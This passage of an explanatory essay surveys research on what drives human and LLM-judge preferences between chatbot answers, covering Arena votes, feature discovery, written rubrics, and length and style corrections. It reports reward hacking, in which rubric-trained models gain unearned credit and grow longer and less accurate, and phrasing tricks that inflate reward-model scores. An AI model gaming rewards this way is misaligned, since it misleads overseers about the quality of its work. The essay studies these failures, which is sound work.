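In Arena votes, structured formatting scored 0.17 and wordiness 0.16, while conciseness scored −0.09. On another dataset, wordiness scored 0.30 and 0.32 with two sets of expert raters, 0.37 with both sets of non-experts, and 0.38 with GPT-4 Turbo as judge. Experts also favored wordiness, though they seem to favor it slightly less than the other judges do.

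Refusing to answer scored only −0.05 in Arena votes because the formula gives a score near zero to any trait that rarely appears, however strongly people react to it. A different method found that refusals had one of the largest effects in the dataset.

### Finding features before naming them

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) find the differences numerically, then use a language model to describe them. In VibeCheck and Inverse Constitutional AI, by contrast, a language model has to identify a difference before the software can measure it.

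They first convert each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers in which texts with similar meanings get similar values. Subtracting one answer's numbers from the other's captures how the two differ, but in a form nobody can read. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, using only about four for any one pair. Because it can use so few at a time, each feature has to capture something that recurs across many pairs, often something a person would recognise.

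GPT-5 reads five pairs of answers in which a feature is strong and describes how the answers in each pair differ. A smaller model applies that description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if the results correlate with the feature's numerical values. This filters out descriptions that fit only the five examples.

Finally, they estimate how each feature relates to people's choices:

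P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a + b × feature + c × difference in length))

The weight b shows whether people tend to choose or avoid answers with the feature when length is the same. The researchers convert it into a change in win rate. They applied the method to seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. Some of the results were:

| Source of the choices | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate, in percentage points |
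|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses slang or informal language | +7 |

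The Arena result on refusals is the most worrying. Movva and colleagues read the response pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and found that one model had usually declined a toxic request while the other had complied, often with unsafe content. Visitors overwhelmingly chose the unsafe answer. Some may have been testing what the models would do, but a reward model learns from their choices regardless of the reason.

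The researchers trained a reward model on Arena votes, and it picked the safe answer in 8.9% of safety tests, compared with 25% for random choice. After they reversed the votes on the 1,000 pairs with the strongest refusal feature, its safety score rose to 46.2%, with no clear loss on other abilities such as mathematics. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation, because changing those votes changed the model. Reversing them also moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet above Gemini 1.5 Pro in the Arena ranking.

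Different datasets can record opposite preferences about the same feature. For example, Arena visitors liked an informal tone, while PRISM participants disliked it. Developers often train on several datasets at once, so opposing preferences may cancel out without anyone having decided which the model should follow.

A dataset can only reveal preferences about things that vary among its answers. If every answer is equally serious, votes can't show whether people want jokes. The answers in PRISM differed mainly in style and in whether they engaged with a topic at all. The answers in Community Alignment came from one model that had instructions to express diverse values, and they differed more in content.

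Together, the features predicted choices with an average AUC of 0.672. AUC is the chance that, given one pair that A won and another that B won, the formula gives A better odds in the pair that A won. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. A reward model, which learns from the same choices but does not show which qualities drive its predictions, reached 0.766, so the named features achieved about two-thirds of its improvement over guessing.

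Movva and colleagues say their method found over one and a half times as many statistically significant preferences as Inverse Constitutional AI, including Arena preferences that the latter missed. It also found that 18% of raters in Community Alignment preferred paragraphs to lists, unlike the majority. Learning each person's taste for lists from 16 of their conversations raised AUC slightly, by up to 1.1 points. There was almost no gain on PRISM, which has only about six conversations per person.

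The software in *Dataset Featurization* (Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues, 2025) keeps the descriptions that most help a language model predict the wording of the original texts. It doesn't use anyone's choices to select these features, but preference models built on them matched or beat models built on features that experts had written.

### The preferences of LLM judges

Developers increasingly use LLM judges in place of people, so it matters what those judges reward. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) applied sparse autoencoders to the choices that GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash made when comparing 27,734 pairs of answers that people had already judged.

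All three models favoured answers that focus on concrete structures and measurable processes over ones that embrace flexibility and uncertainty. People leaned slightly the other way. GPT-5.1 and Claude were about six percentage points less likely than people to choose answers that fulfil harmful requests. Only Claude marked answers down for taking a personal stance without mentioning the limitations of AI.

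GPT-5.1 preferred answers from OpenAI's models 12 percentage points more often than people did. In about a quarter of the cases where it chose an OpenAI answer and people didn't, the feature for harmful requests was active. Some of the apparent favouritism may therefore be a preference for how OpenAI's models handle such requests.

Wedgwood and colleagues also tested legal and academic advice from Reddit. GPT-5.1 was more cautious than Reddit users about suing people or installing surveillance equipment, and it preferred longer, more formal academic advice. It agreed with users only about 30% of the time, whereas random choices would agree half the time. Such consistent disagreement could reflect a real difference in taste, but swapped labels would also produce it, so the labels need checking before anyone relies on these results.

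The study also shows a trade-off between explaining choices and predicting them. Each method in the table produced 32 features. Principal component analysis (PCA) is a standard technique for finding the directions in which data vary most.

| Method | Features with a reliable description | AUC for GPT-5.1's choices |
|---|---|---|
| PCA on the differences between answers | 4 | 0.63 |
| Sparse autoencoder on the differences | 18 | 0.61 |
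| PCA on a network that had learned to predict the choices | 0–4 | 0.81 |
| Sparse autoencoder on the same network | 4–6 | 0.81 |

The network predicted GPT-5.1's choices far better than the simpler methods did, but the researchers could describe very few of the features they extracted from it. Part of its advantage may come from having the user's prompt as input, which the simpler methods did not have.

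### Checking whether the named quality is the real reason

The sustainability result shows how a feature can predict choices without causing them. In Community Alignment, mentioning sustainability was associated with a 34-point lower win rate. Hostility to the subject is an unlikely explanation, because 75% of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was irrelevant to what users had asked, so raters were probably rejecting answers for being off topic. A reward model could still learn to give lower scores to answers that mention sustainability, even where it is relevant, because it learns whatever predicts the choice, causal or not.

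Rewriting an answer tests more directly whether a quality caused a preference. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to reward models. When a language model suggested that a reward model had scored an answer higher for its friendly tone, for example, the researchers added friendliness to the lower-scoring answer and removed it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. The explanation passed if the lower score rose and the higher score fell.

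Most explanations failed the rewriting test. For one reward model, GPT-4o's explanations could be used to predict which answer had scored higher about 75% of the time, but only 36% of them passed in both directions. Across three reward models, the pass rate was between 35% and 38%. Training smaller models on the test results raised it to between 38% and 48%. Clumsy rewriting may have caused some failures, and removing one good quality might not lower the score of an answer that has several others. Even so, the results show that an explanation can't be trusted just because it is plausible and predicts well.

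He and colleagues used the method to find tricks that raised scores without improving the answer, such as replacing "you can expect around 70% accuracy" with "you may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%". Training the reward models on examples in which the worse answer used such tricks made the models less susceptible to them. These results are about reward models, but the same test would work on people's choices.

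People's own explanations offer a weaker check. Some Community Alignment raters wrote down why they chose an answer, and 60% of their explanations matched at least one of the roughly four features active in that pair, compared with 33% for inactive features. This suggests that the software isn't naming qualities at random. But an LLM judged the matches, and the psychological experiments give good reason to doubt that people always know why they chose something. *From Weights to Words* (2026) relies more heavily on stated reasons, condensing them into a few named dimensions that someone can inspect and edit.

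Agreement between LLM judges doesn't rule out a bias they share. An axis could pass VibeCheck's kappa test even if both judges made the same mistake on it, and one of the two judges is a smaller model related to the one that proposed the axes. Using models from different companies may not remove the bias, since GPT-5.1, Claude and Gemini all leaned towards concreteness while people leaned away from it. A better check is to have people score a sample of the same pairs without seeing the judges' scores. Reversing the choices, as Findeis and colleagues did, also helps because a judge can't pass that test by relying on its usual preferences.

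Missing qualities are harder to find, because a list doesn't show what it leaves out. Comparing VibeCheck's list with differences that people found independently showed that it had missed invented facts. Comparing a list's predictions with a reward model's shows roughly how much is missing. Trying another discovery method may also help, as it did with the Arena refusals. But *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) compared several methods on the same examples, and three of them scored almost the same: 0.686 with 20 criteria, 0.689 with 74 and 0.691 with 101. Either these methods miss the same qualities, or much of what remains is hard to put into words.

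## Tests of how much of a preference can be written down

People may share standards that they can't put into words. Philosophers call this tacit knowledge, which Michael Polanyi summed up in 1966 as "we can know more than we can tell". Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd, but few could describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same.

The sociologist Harry Collins later distinguished bodily tacit knowledge, such as a cyclist's sense of balance, from tacit knowledge that belongs to a social group and is acquired by taking part in it. Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch gave the example of writing a genuine love letter, which nobody can reduce to fixed instructions because people keep changing what counts as genuine. If good writing is similar, even a careful rubric will miss some of it.

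### Three ways to predict the same choice

In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, published in October 2026, Alexander Spangher and colleagues tried to measure how much of people's preferences written standards miss. They collected 2.8 million texts from seven fields: coding, mathematics, law, academia, journalism, fiction and humour. Each text came with a record of how people had treated it, such as whether editors had put a news article on a homepage or Reddit users had upvoted a story. The judgements therefore came from people's ordinary activity rather than from recruited raters. The researchers turned these records into 42 prediction tasks, such as telling popular stories from unpopular ones.

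For each task, the researchers compared three kinds of predictor. The first uses only checks that a program can run, such as whether a proposed software change makes a failing test pass. The second adds criteria written in words and scored by an LLM judge, such as whether a story reads aloud without stumbles. The third, which they call the full model, is a small Llama model trained directly on the texts and people's choices, so it can use patterns that nobody has named.

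The verifiability gap is the improvement from adding written criteria to the checks. The articulability gap is the further improvement from using the full model. It represents the part of a shared preference that a model can learn from examples but the written criteria don't capture.

To test the criteria fairly, the researchers ran four programs that search examples for features that predict choices, and drew on 53,413 criteria published in rubrics, professional guidance and community rules. They then used software to reword the LLM judge's instructions until further changes stopped helping.

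The measure of accuracy was AUC, which here is the chance that a predictor scores a text people preferred higher than one they didn't. Suppose two popular stories score 0.9 and 0.4, and two unpopular ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The popular story scores higher in three of the four possible pairings of a popular story with an unpopular one, so the AUC is 0.75.

### A worked example with stories

On the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, people write short stories in response to a prompt and readers vote on them. The checks predicted popularity with an AUC of 0.609, the checks and criteria together reached 0.665, and the full model reached 0.792. Since guessing scores 0.5, Spangher and colleagues compare how far each predictor gets above that:

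articulated share = (AUC with criteria − 0.5) ÷ (AUC of full model − 0.5)

For stories this is 0.165 ÷ 0.292, or about 57%. The checks alone account for 37%. These are shares of what the full model can predict, which is only part of what makes readers upvote a story. The full model still ranks about one pair in five in the wrong order.

The full model may also have learned signals that have little to do with quality. For jokes, the time of posting helps predict votes. For stories, the researchers listed 70 suspect features, including the number of short paragraphs and the amount of dialogue punctuation. When they removed the part of the full model's scores that a simple formula could predict from these features, its AUC fell to 0.737. If the criteria's AUC stays at 0.665, the articulated share rises to about 70% (0.165 ÷ 0.237).

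The true share could be closer to either figure. Short paragraphs may be part of what makes a story enjoyable, in which case the adjustment removed some real quality and 70% is too high. Some of the criteria's accuracy may also come from the suspect features, which would be another reason to prefer a lower figure. Even after the adjustment, the full model predicted votes on stories better than the criteria did.

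The researchers made the same adjustment on 13 tasks, and the full model stayed ahead of the criteria on only three: votes on stories, citations of academic papers, and public comments on proposed regulations, where the lead was too small to mean much. Spangher and colleagues consider the other ten results uninformative, because the adjustment can remove quality along with the suspect signals. That is reasonable, but the evidence for an articulability gap is still much stronger for stories and citations than for most other tasks.

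### Differences between fields

According to Spangher and colleagues, written criteria cover at least 85% of the predictable preference in coding, mathematics, law and journalism, and between 61% and 85% in humour, fiction and peer review. Individual tasks vary more. The table gives some of their results before the adjustment for suspect signals, with the articulated share calculated from the AUCs.

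| What people decided | Checks | Checks and criteria | Full model | Articulated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which stories to upvote | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% |
| Which papers to cite | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.884 | 58% |
| Which software changes to accept | 0.550 | 0.638 | 0.692 | 72% |
| Which mathematics answers to upvote | 0.575 | 0.640 | 0.688 | 74% |
| Which jokes to upvote | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 85% |
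| Which BBC articles to read most | 0.672 | 0.778 | 0.823 | 86% |
| Which news to put on a homepage | 0.643 | 0.729 | 0.740 | 95% |

Even in mathematics, people's votes depend on more than whether an answer is right. Correctness checks poorly predicted which answer the person asking would accept. Criteria such as a brief argument without gaps predicted this better.

Written criteria covered most of what made a joke popular, though programs could measure little of it. This surprised Spangher and colleagues, who had expected humour to be among the hardest fields to put into words. Two of the best criteria were whether a joke sets up a misdirection and whether people would want to share it. The second comes close to asking the LLM judge to predict the votes. They acknowledge that judges probably rely on what they learned about jokes in training, so "articulable" here means that a particular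 judge can apply the criterion. A person given the same few words might do much worse. Similarly, Clifford and colleagues found that different models applied the same written principle differently.

How much of a preference criteria can cover also seems to depend on who is judging. Criteria covered more of the choices made by experts picking a few winners than of crowd votes, and the gap tended to be larger when more people took part in each judgement (correlation 0.46). This fits Collins's idea that groups hold some knowledge collectively, but crowds and experts also judge different texts for different purposes, which might explain the difference instead.

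Some of the comparisons are fragile too. Spangher and colleagues report no articulability gap for an expert list of the year's best very short stories, but the full model predicted that list less well than the criteria did, perhaps because it had only 1,568 stories to work with. For peer review, the criteria seemed to cover only 61% of what could be predicted about whether a conference accepted a paper. After the adjustment for suspect features, however, the full model did slightly worse than the criteria. Those features, which included grammatical slips and a link to the paper's code, together predicted acceptance better than the criteria did, so the apparent gap may have little to do with unwritten scientific standards.

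### Whether better criteria would close the gap

An articulability gap could simply mean that the researchers missed some good criteria. For stories, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and the trend suggested that it would level off at about 0.668. To estimate what further searching would add, Spangher and colleagues borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they haven't seen. If most of the animals in the latest catch belong to known species, few species probably remain to be found. In the same way, the researchers looked at how many criteria in the latest round of searching were new:

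remaining gain ≤ gain from the latest round × share of new criteria ÷ (1 − share of new criteria)

If the latest round raised the AUC by 0.006 and 40% of its criteria were new, further searching should add at most 0.006 × 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or 0.004, assuming that searches tend to find the most valuable criteria first. The researchers checked this limit at points partway through earlier searches, and the rest of the search never exceeded it in 30 checks. But for five tasks, including citations and the BBC's most-read articles, the limit was more than 0.05, so better criteria could still narrow those gaps.

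The LLM judge might also be too weak to apply good criteria properly. The researchers estimated that perfect instructions would add at most 0.05 to the AUC and a perfect judge at most 0.031, both less than the 0.127 gap for stories. They also tried several ways of combining the criteria, including ones that allow for interactions, such as dialogue helping only in a fast-paced story, but none made a difference.

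It is harder to say what the criteria miss. Two people read texts that scored high under the full model and low under the criteria, and often mentioned clear writing, a twist or novelty. The criteria plausibly miss novelty because an LLM judge that sees one story at a time can't easily tell whether the story's idea is new to the forum, while the full model has learned from thousands of other stories. But in a stricter comparison with similar texts, no annotator named a property that consistently set these texts apart on any of 13 tasks.

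Spangher and colleagues measured what one trained model predicts that their criteria don't, and ruled out some other explanations for the difference. They don't claim to have measured a person's tacit knowledge. No expert wrote a rubric specifically for the study, and such a rubric might have captured more. They also trained the full model only once per task, so another run could give a somewhat different gap. Their records are also imperfect measures of preference, since people may cite a paper because it is famous.

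Most of the texts are things people wrote, such as stories, news articles and software changes, rather than chatbot answers. A developer therefore can't use the 57% for stories to estimate how much of users' preference between two chatbots a rubric would capture. The figure still makes it less likely that every shared preference could be written down with enough effort.

### Turning expectations about code into checks

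A programmer may reject working code because it is hard to read or ignores a project's conventions. In *SWE-IF* (first titled *Vibe Checker*), Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to turn some of these expectations into automatic checks. They started with more than 800 rules from a tool that checks Python code for problems, and added some about documentation. They removed rules that overlapped, rarely applied or were too easy to follow, which left 30.

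One instruction limits every line to a set number of characters, usually 79 or 88. Another limits how many branches a function may have, since code with many "if" statements is hard to follow. A program can check whether the code follows each instruction, so a developer doesn't need an LLM judge.

The researchers added five suitable instructions to each of 2,195 programming problems and tested 31 models. The best model, Claude 4 Opus, followed all five instructions only 47% of the time when given them at once on everyday programming tasks. Adding more instructions also made models more likely to write code that didn't work. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may do much better.

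Zhong and colleagues then compared the results with the models' coding ratings on Chatbot Arena, by then called LMArena, which come from visitors' votes. They combined the share of problems a model solved with the share of instructions it obeyed when given one at a time:

combined score = w × instructions obeyed + (1 − w) × problems solved

For everyday programming, the combined score correlated most strongly with the ratings when w was 0.4. When the researchers compared only the order of the models, the best w was 0.7. The table applies the 0.4 weight to three of the models.

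| Model | Problems solved | Instructions obeyed | Combined score | Arena coding rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus | 51.1% | 88.8% | 66.1 | 1481 |
| GPT-5 | 46.5% | 82.9% | 61.1 | 1467 |
| o4-mini | 52.3% | 84.8% | 65.3 | 1428 |

Claude 4 Opus solved slightly fewer problems than o4-mini but obeyed more instructions, and voters preferred it. The combined score also ranks Claude 4 Opus above o4-mini. However, it ranks GPT-5 below o4-mini, even though voters clearly preferred GPT-5.

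Zhong and colleagues found that a mixture of two measures, instruction following and problem solving, matched the ratings clearly better than either measure alone, on both everyday tasks and contest problems. They chose the weight that gave the strongest correlation, which guaranteed that the mixture would do at least as well as either measure but not that it would do better. When they used each measure alone to predict the order of the models, instruction following was the better predictor for everyday programming and problem solving was better for contests.

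This doesn't show that voters care about line length. They may never have asked for anything like the 30 instructions, and a model that follows them well may be better in other ways that people notice. The test also states each expectation in the prompt, whereas a user who says that code feels wrong is often complaining about something they never thought to ask for.

### Choosing texts by written criteria

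An articulability gap matters in practice if it changes which texts a system selects. Spangher and colleagues first tested this on stories that people had already judged, comparing each predictor's top-ranked story for 523 prompts. The full model's top choice was a popular story 72.8% of the time, only about six percentage points more often than the 66.7% achieved using the criteria. A random pick was popular 54.2% of the time.

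The researchers then tested both predictors on stories, jokes and mathematics answers written by language models, mixed with some written by people. Nobody had voted on the generated texts, so the researchers could only compare the two predictors' rankings with each other. On average, the full model's top-ranked text placed above 71% of the texts in the criteria's ranking, and the criteria's top-ranked text placed above 69% in the full model's ranking.

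Spangher and colleagues conclude that selecting by written criteria discards the part of a preference that isn't written down. They reason that the full model can learn most of what the criteria reward, so its top choice will usually meet the criteria too, whereas the top choice under the criteria may lack the qualities they don't measure. For a prompt about a necromancer, the top choice under the criteria was a scene between a master and an apprentice that was half dialogue and kept raising the stakes. The full model's top choice was a first-person account with no dialogue and a stronger voice. Each predictor ranked the other's choice around tenth out of 22.

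The difference between 71% and 69% is very small, and it went the other way for mathematics answers. Spangher and colleagues say it could arise because the criteria are scored on only four levels. In the larger of two tests with stories, the criteria ranked a human-written story first in 74% of cases, compared with 55% for the full model. If readers would have preferred the human stories, the criteria may have chosen better, perhaps because the full model had learned from human posts and generated stories were unfamiliar to it. Readers would have to judge the generated texts to settle this. The researchers also didn't train a model on either predictor, so the result can't show what a model trained on criteria would lose.

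### Training models on rubrics

Other researchers have trained models on written criteria. When a question has a known answer, a developer can reward a language model for getting it right. Most requests have no known answer, so developers increasingly give each prompt its own rubric and use the rubric score as the reward. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that checking against a known answer is equivalent to using a rubric with a single criterion.

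An LLM judge decides which criteria an answer meets. If every criterion describes something desirable, the reward is:

reward = total weight of the criteria met ÷ total weight of all criteria

Suppose a rubric for a question about fever gives 5 points for naming the likely cause, 3 for saying when to see a doctor and 2 for recommending fluids. An answer that names the cause and recommends fluids gets 7 out of 10, or 0.7. If it also says when to see a doctor, it gets 10 out of 10, or 1. It would still get 1 if it recommended a dangerous dose of medicine, because no criterion mentions the dose. A model trained with this score as its reward has a reason to add whatever the rubric mentions, but little reason to avoid mistakes the rubric doesn't cover.

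Training on rubrics can improve a model. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) compared a model's answers before and after rubric training, using two LLM judges that didn't see the rubric. In dialogue and writing, both judges preferred the trained model. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric research, describes another study in which combining rubrics for open-ended questions with exact checks for closed ones worked better than either alone.

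*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), from the data company Scale AI, describes the clearest failure. Reward hacking means raising a score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on medical and scientific questions. To separate failures caused by a weak judge from those caused by the rubric itself, they used a weak judge in some training runs and a strong one in others. Three leading models then checked the results.

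With the weak judge, the trained model increasingly got credit it hadn't earned. In medicine, the share of newly credited criteria that all three checkers rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training, while with the strong judge it stayed between 15% and 21%. In about a third of the errors across all the runs, a criterion required two things and the judge accepted an answer containing only one.

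Using a strong judge didn't solve the other problem. The three checkers preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without it. The table shows how their ratings, on a seven-point scale, changed after training.

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
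| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The rubrics' wording suggests a reason. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% rewarded it for being correct or leaving something out. Listing what a good answer should contain is easier than listing every way it could be wrong or tedious. During training, the model's answers became longer and made more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues note that this is a correlation and suggest testing it by changing the weights or adding criteria that penalise particular faults.

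No person compared the answers in these tests, and the three LLM judges may share biases. LLM judges often favour long answers, but these preferred the shorter ones, perhaps because being asked to rate conciseness drew their attention to length.

In the same study, the model trained with the strong judge kept improving until the end of training on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by doctors, yet judges without a rubric still preferred the original model's answers. A developer who looked only at rubric scores could miss the problem. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes checking the training judge against a stronger model every 20 steps. This can catch a judge that gives too much credit, but if both judges use the same rubric, neither is likely to penalise faults the rubric leaves out. People in Shankar and colleagues' study often added criteria when they saw new kinds of mistakes,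 which isn't possible with a rubric fixed before training.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also reports a failure in medicine, where training on rubrics for clinical consultations made the model's answers four times as long. Two judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model, one in about two-thirds of comparisons and the other in nearly all of them. The success in writing is more surprising, because Spangher and colleagues' criteria missed so much of readers' taste in stories. An incomplete rubric can probably still improve a model's writing if it covers the model's most obvious faults and doesn't reward padding.

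## Leaderboards built from votes on anonymous answers

A rubric misses whatever its author left out. A public vote avoids this problem because visitors only say which of two answers they prefer, without having to specify criteria. The best-known vote of this kind began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It got its own site, lmarena.ai, in September 2024 (LMSYS, *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena*, 2024). It became a company in April 2025 and changed its name from LMArena to Arena in January 2026, when it had more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries.

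*Chatbot Arena*, the project's original paper by Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, described a site with about 240,000 votes. By 22 November 2026, the site's text ranking covered 427 models and 9.2 million votes (Arena, 2026).

### From votes to ratings

A visitor types a prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models. The visitor chooses the better answer, calls it a tie or says both are bad, and only then learns the models' names. Votes after the names appear don't count, according to Arena's *FAQ*. If the visitor continues the conversation, the site draws two new models and gives both the winning answer as the conversation history.

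Arena also discards some votes. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* describes filters for prompts meant to make a model reveal its identity (less than 4% of votes in July 2025), surplus copies of very common prompts (about 10%), and people whose voting looks arbitrary.

Ranking models by win rate would be unfair, because a model that mostly met weak opponents would look strong. Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each model a rating and adjusts all the ratings until they predict the votes as well as possible. The formula is the same one that developers use for reward models, on a different scale:

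P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−(rating of A − rating of B) ÷ 400))

In the November ranking, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527 and Gemini 4 Argon second with 1,520. The seven-point gap means that voters should prefer Carbon to Argon about 51% of the time, leaving ties aside. They should prefer Carbon to Claude Fable 5.2, in eighth place with 1,502, about 54% of the time. Even Granite 4.1 8B, a small and very cheap model rated 1,305, should beat Carbon in more than one comparison in five.

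Ratings give an expected win rate for any two models, even if voters have never compared them directly. If A is rated 100 points above B and B is rated 100 above C, A should beat B 64% of the time and C 76% of the time. This assumes that a single number can describe a model's strength. If A writes better stories and C writes better code, how often A beats C depends on what people ask.

Because the ratings are estimates, Arena also publishes a range of ranks for each model. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose entire margin of error lies above its own. Two models are tied if their ranges overlap, even when one is listed above the other.

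Arena can also adjust the formula to correct for known biases. Since March 2026, it has turned one in ten ordinary chats with a single model into a comparison, and since May it has counted the votes. These voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena added a term to the formula for each bias to remove it from the ratings.

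### Adding style to the formula

The site's operators had already used this technique on style. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) asked why GPT-4o mini, a small model, ranked so high and Claude so low, when people's experience suggested otherwise. The researchers added four features of the answers to the formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + w₄d₄))

Here a and b are the two models' strengths, each d measures how much the answers differ in length, lists, headings or bold type, and each weight w measures how strongly that feature is associated with winning. For length, d starts as A's length minus B's, divided by their combined length, so an extra 20 tokens (words or parts of words) counts for far more when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens than when they have 500 and 520. The researchers then rescale each d so that a typical difference equals 1.

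| Feature | Weight with all four features | Weight without length |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 |
| Headings | 0.024 | 0.044 |
| Bold type | 0.019 | 0.056 |

Of the stylistic features, length affects votes most. Between two equally strong models, an answer that is longer by a typical amount should win about 56% of the time. That advantage equals 43 rating points, more than the 34-point gap between first and fifteenth place in November 2026. Formatting seems to matter more when the analysis leaves out length, presumably because longer answers tend to contain more formatting.

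Setting every d to zero gives an estimate of how often each model would win if both answers had the same length and formatting. The next table shows how some ranks changed. Models could share a rank. "Hard prompts" are a subset made up of more demanding requests.

| Model | All prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest version) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
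| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

The adjusted ranking was closer to what Claude's admirers had been saying. They may have noticed better content that other voters overlooked because the answers were short and plain, or they may have liked short, plain answers.

The main text ranking now appears to use style control by default. Arena opened a web search ranking in August 2025 that defaulted to the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula for now because, it said, style had different effects there than in ordinary chat. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. If the November ratings include style control, the 51% for Gemini 4 Carbon applies to answers of similar length and formatting, and could be different with the models' natural styles.

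Arena (2025) found that the weights its voters give to style have been fairly stable over time. *SEAL Showdown*, a rival ranking, also adjusts for style, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes strong preferences for length and formatting among its users. Length was also the strongest predictor of ratings in PRISM, so the preference isn't limited to Arena's users.

### Adjusting an LLM judge for length

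AlpacaEval compares answers in pairs, using an LLM judge instead of human voters. A model answers 805 fixed instructions, and the judge, based on GPT-4 Turbo, compares each answer with one from a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. The score is the model's win rate against the baseline.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* how easily length could change a model's win rate. They told models to be either as concise or as detailed as possible. The baseline model's win rate against its own normal answers was 22.9% when it was concise and 64.3% when it was detailed, though its knowledge was the same.

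Their correction resembles Arena's:

P(model beats baseline) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(strength + length effect + instruction effect))

The instruction effect accounts for some tasks being harder for the baseline than others. The length effect levels off, so a huge difference in length counts for little more than a large one. After fitting the formula, Dubois and colleagues set the length effect to zero and recalculate the win rate. Unlike Arena, they estimate a separate length effect for each model. A developer could exploit this by truncating the answers its model would get wrong, so that its losses would look like an effect of length. A small penalty on large length effects discourages this.

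After the correction, the baseline's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction reduced the variation less for other models. Switching from concise to detailed answers raised Claude 2.1's win rate by 15.2 percentage points before the correction and by 12.1 points after it. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) also found that changing the requested length could move one model's corrected win rate from 23% to 29%. Some of these remaining differences may be legitimate, since a detailed answer can be more useful than a terse one.

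Dubois and colleagues also compared AlpacaEval's ranking of 38 models with Chatbot Arena's. The correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98 after the length correction, although the evidence for an improvement was not quite conclusive (p = 0.07). The LLM judge probably favored long answers even more than people did, and the correction brought its ranking closer to theirs. The result doesn't prove that removing the effect of length reveals quality, because the Arena ranking had no style control at the time and so included voters' own preference for long answers.

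Agreement between LLM judges and voters also doesn't show that either is rewarding the right things. *Style Outweighs Substance* compared LLM judges' preferences with concrete measures of safety, knowledge and instruction following, and found no correlation.

### Padding and useful detail

Suppose two models explain how to fill in a tax form. One adds a 100-word worked example, and the other adds 100 words about how stressful taxes can be. The style control formula records the same difference in length for both because it does not account for the content of those words.

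The length adjustment still affects the two models differently, because the weight on length reflects the average effect of extra words on votes. If one model's worked examples win more votes than their length predicts, its rating rises, and if the other model's sympathy wins fewer, its rating falls. The adjustment therefore leaves some credit for unusually good detail but removes credit for ordinary detail, even when that detail is useful.

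LMSYS acknowledges that the effect of an answer's length is hard to separate from the effect of its quality. A model that reasons step by step writes more and is also more likely to be right, so some of the apparent reward for length may be a reward for correct answers. An experiment could separate the two by showing voters long and short versions of the same answer at random, and LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run such trials. They would show how voters respond to length, but not whether the extra text was useful. If a longer answer about taxes included a worked example, for instance, someone would have to check the user's tax forms to learn whether the example helped.

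Whether to adjust a ranking for style depends on what it is for. People choosing a chatbot will get its style along with its content unless they keep asking for a different one, so the unadjusted ranking is a better guide to what they will see. The adjusted ranking is more useful to a developer who wants to know whether a new model gives better information. Adjusting also gives companies less reason to pad their models' answers, which is a good argument for making it the default.

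The method only covers the features in its formula, so a developer could still win votes by making a model warmer or more enthusiastic. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues noticed that newer models on the site seemed more emotionally expressive, and they extended the method to emoji and positive tone. Arena warns that positive answers may also tend to be better ones, so the extension has the same weakness as the original.

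### Llama 4 Maverick

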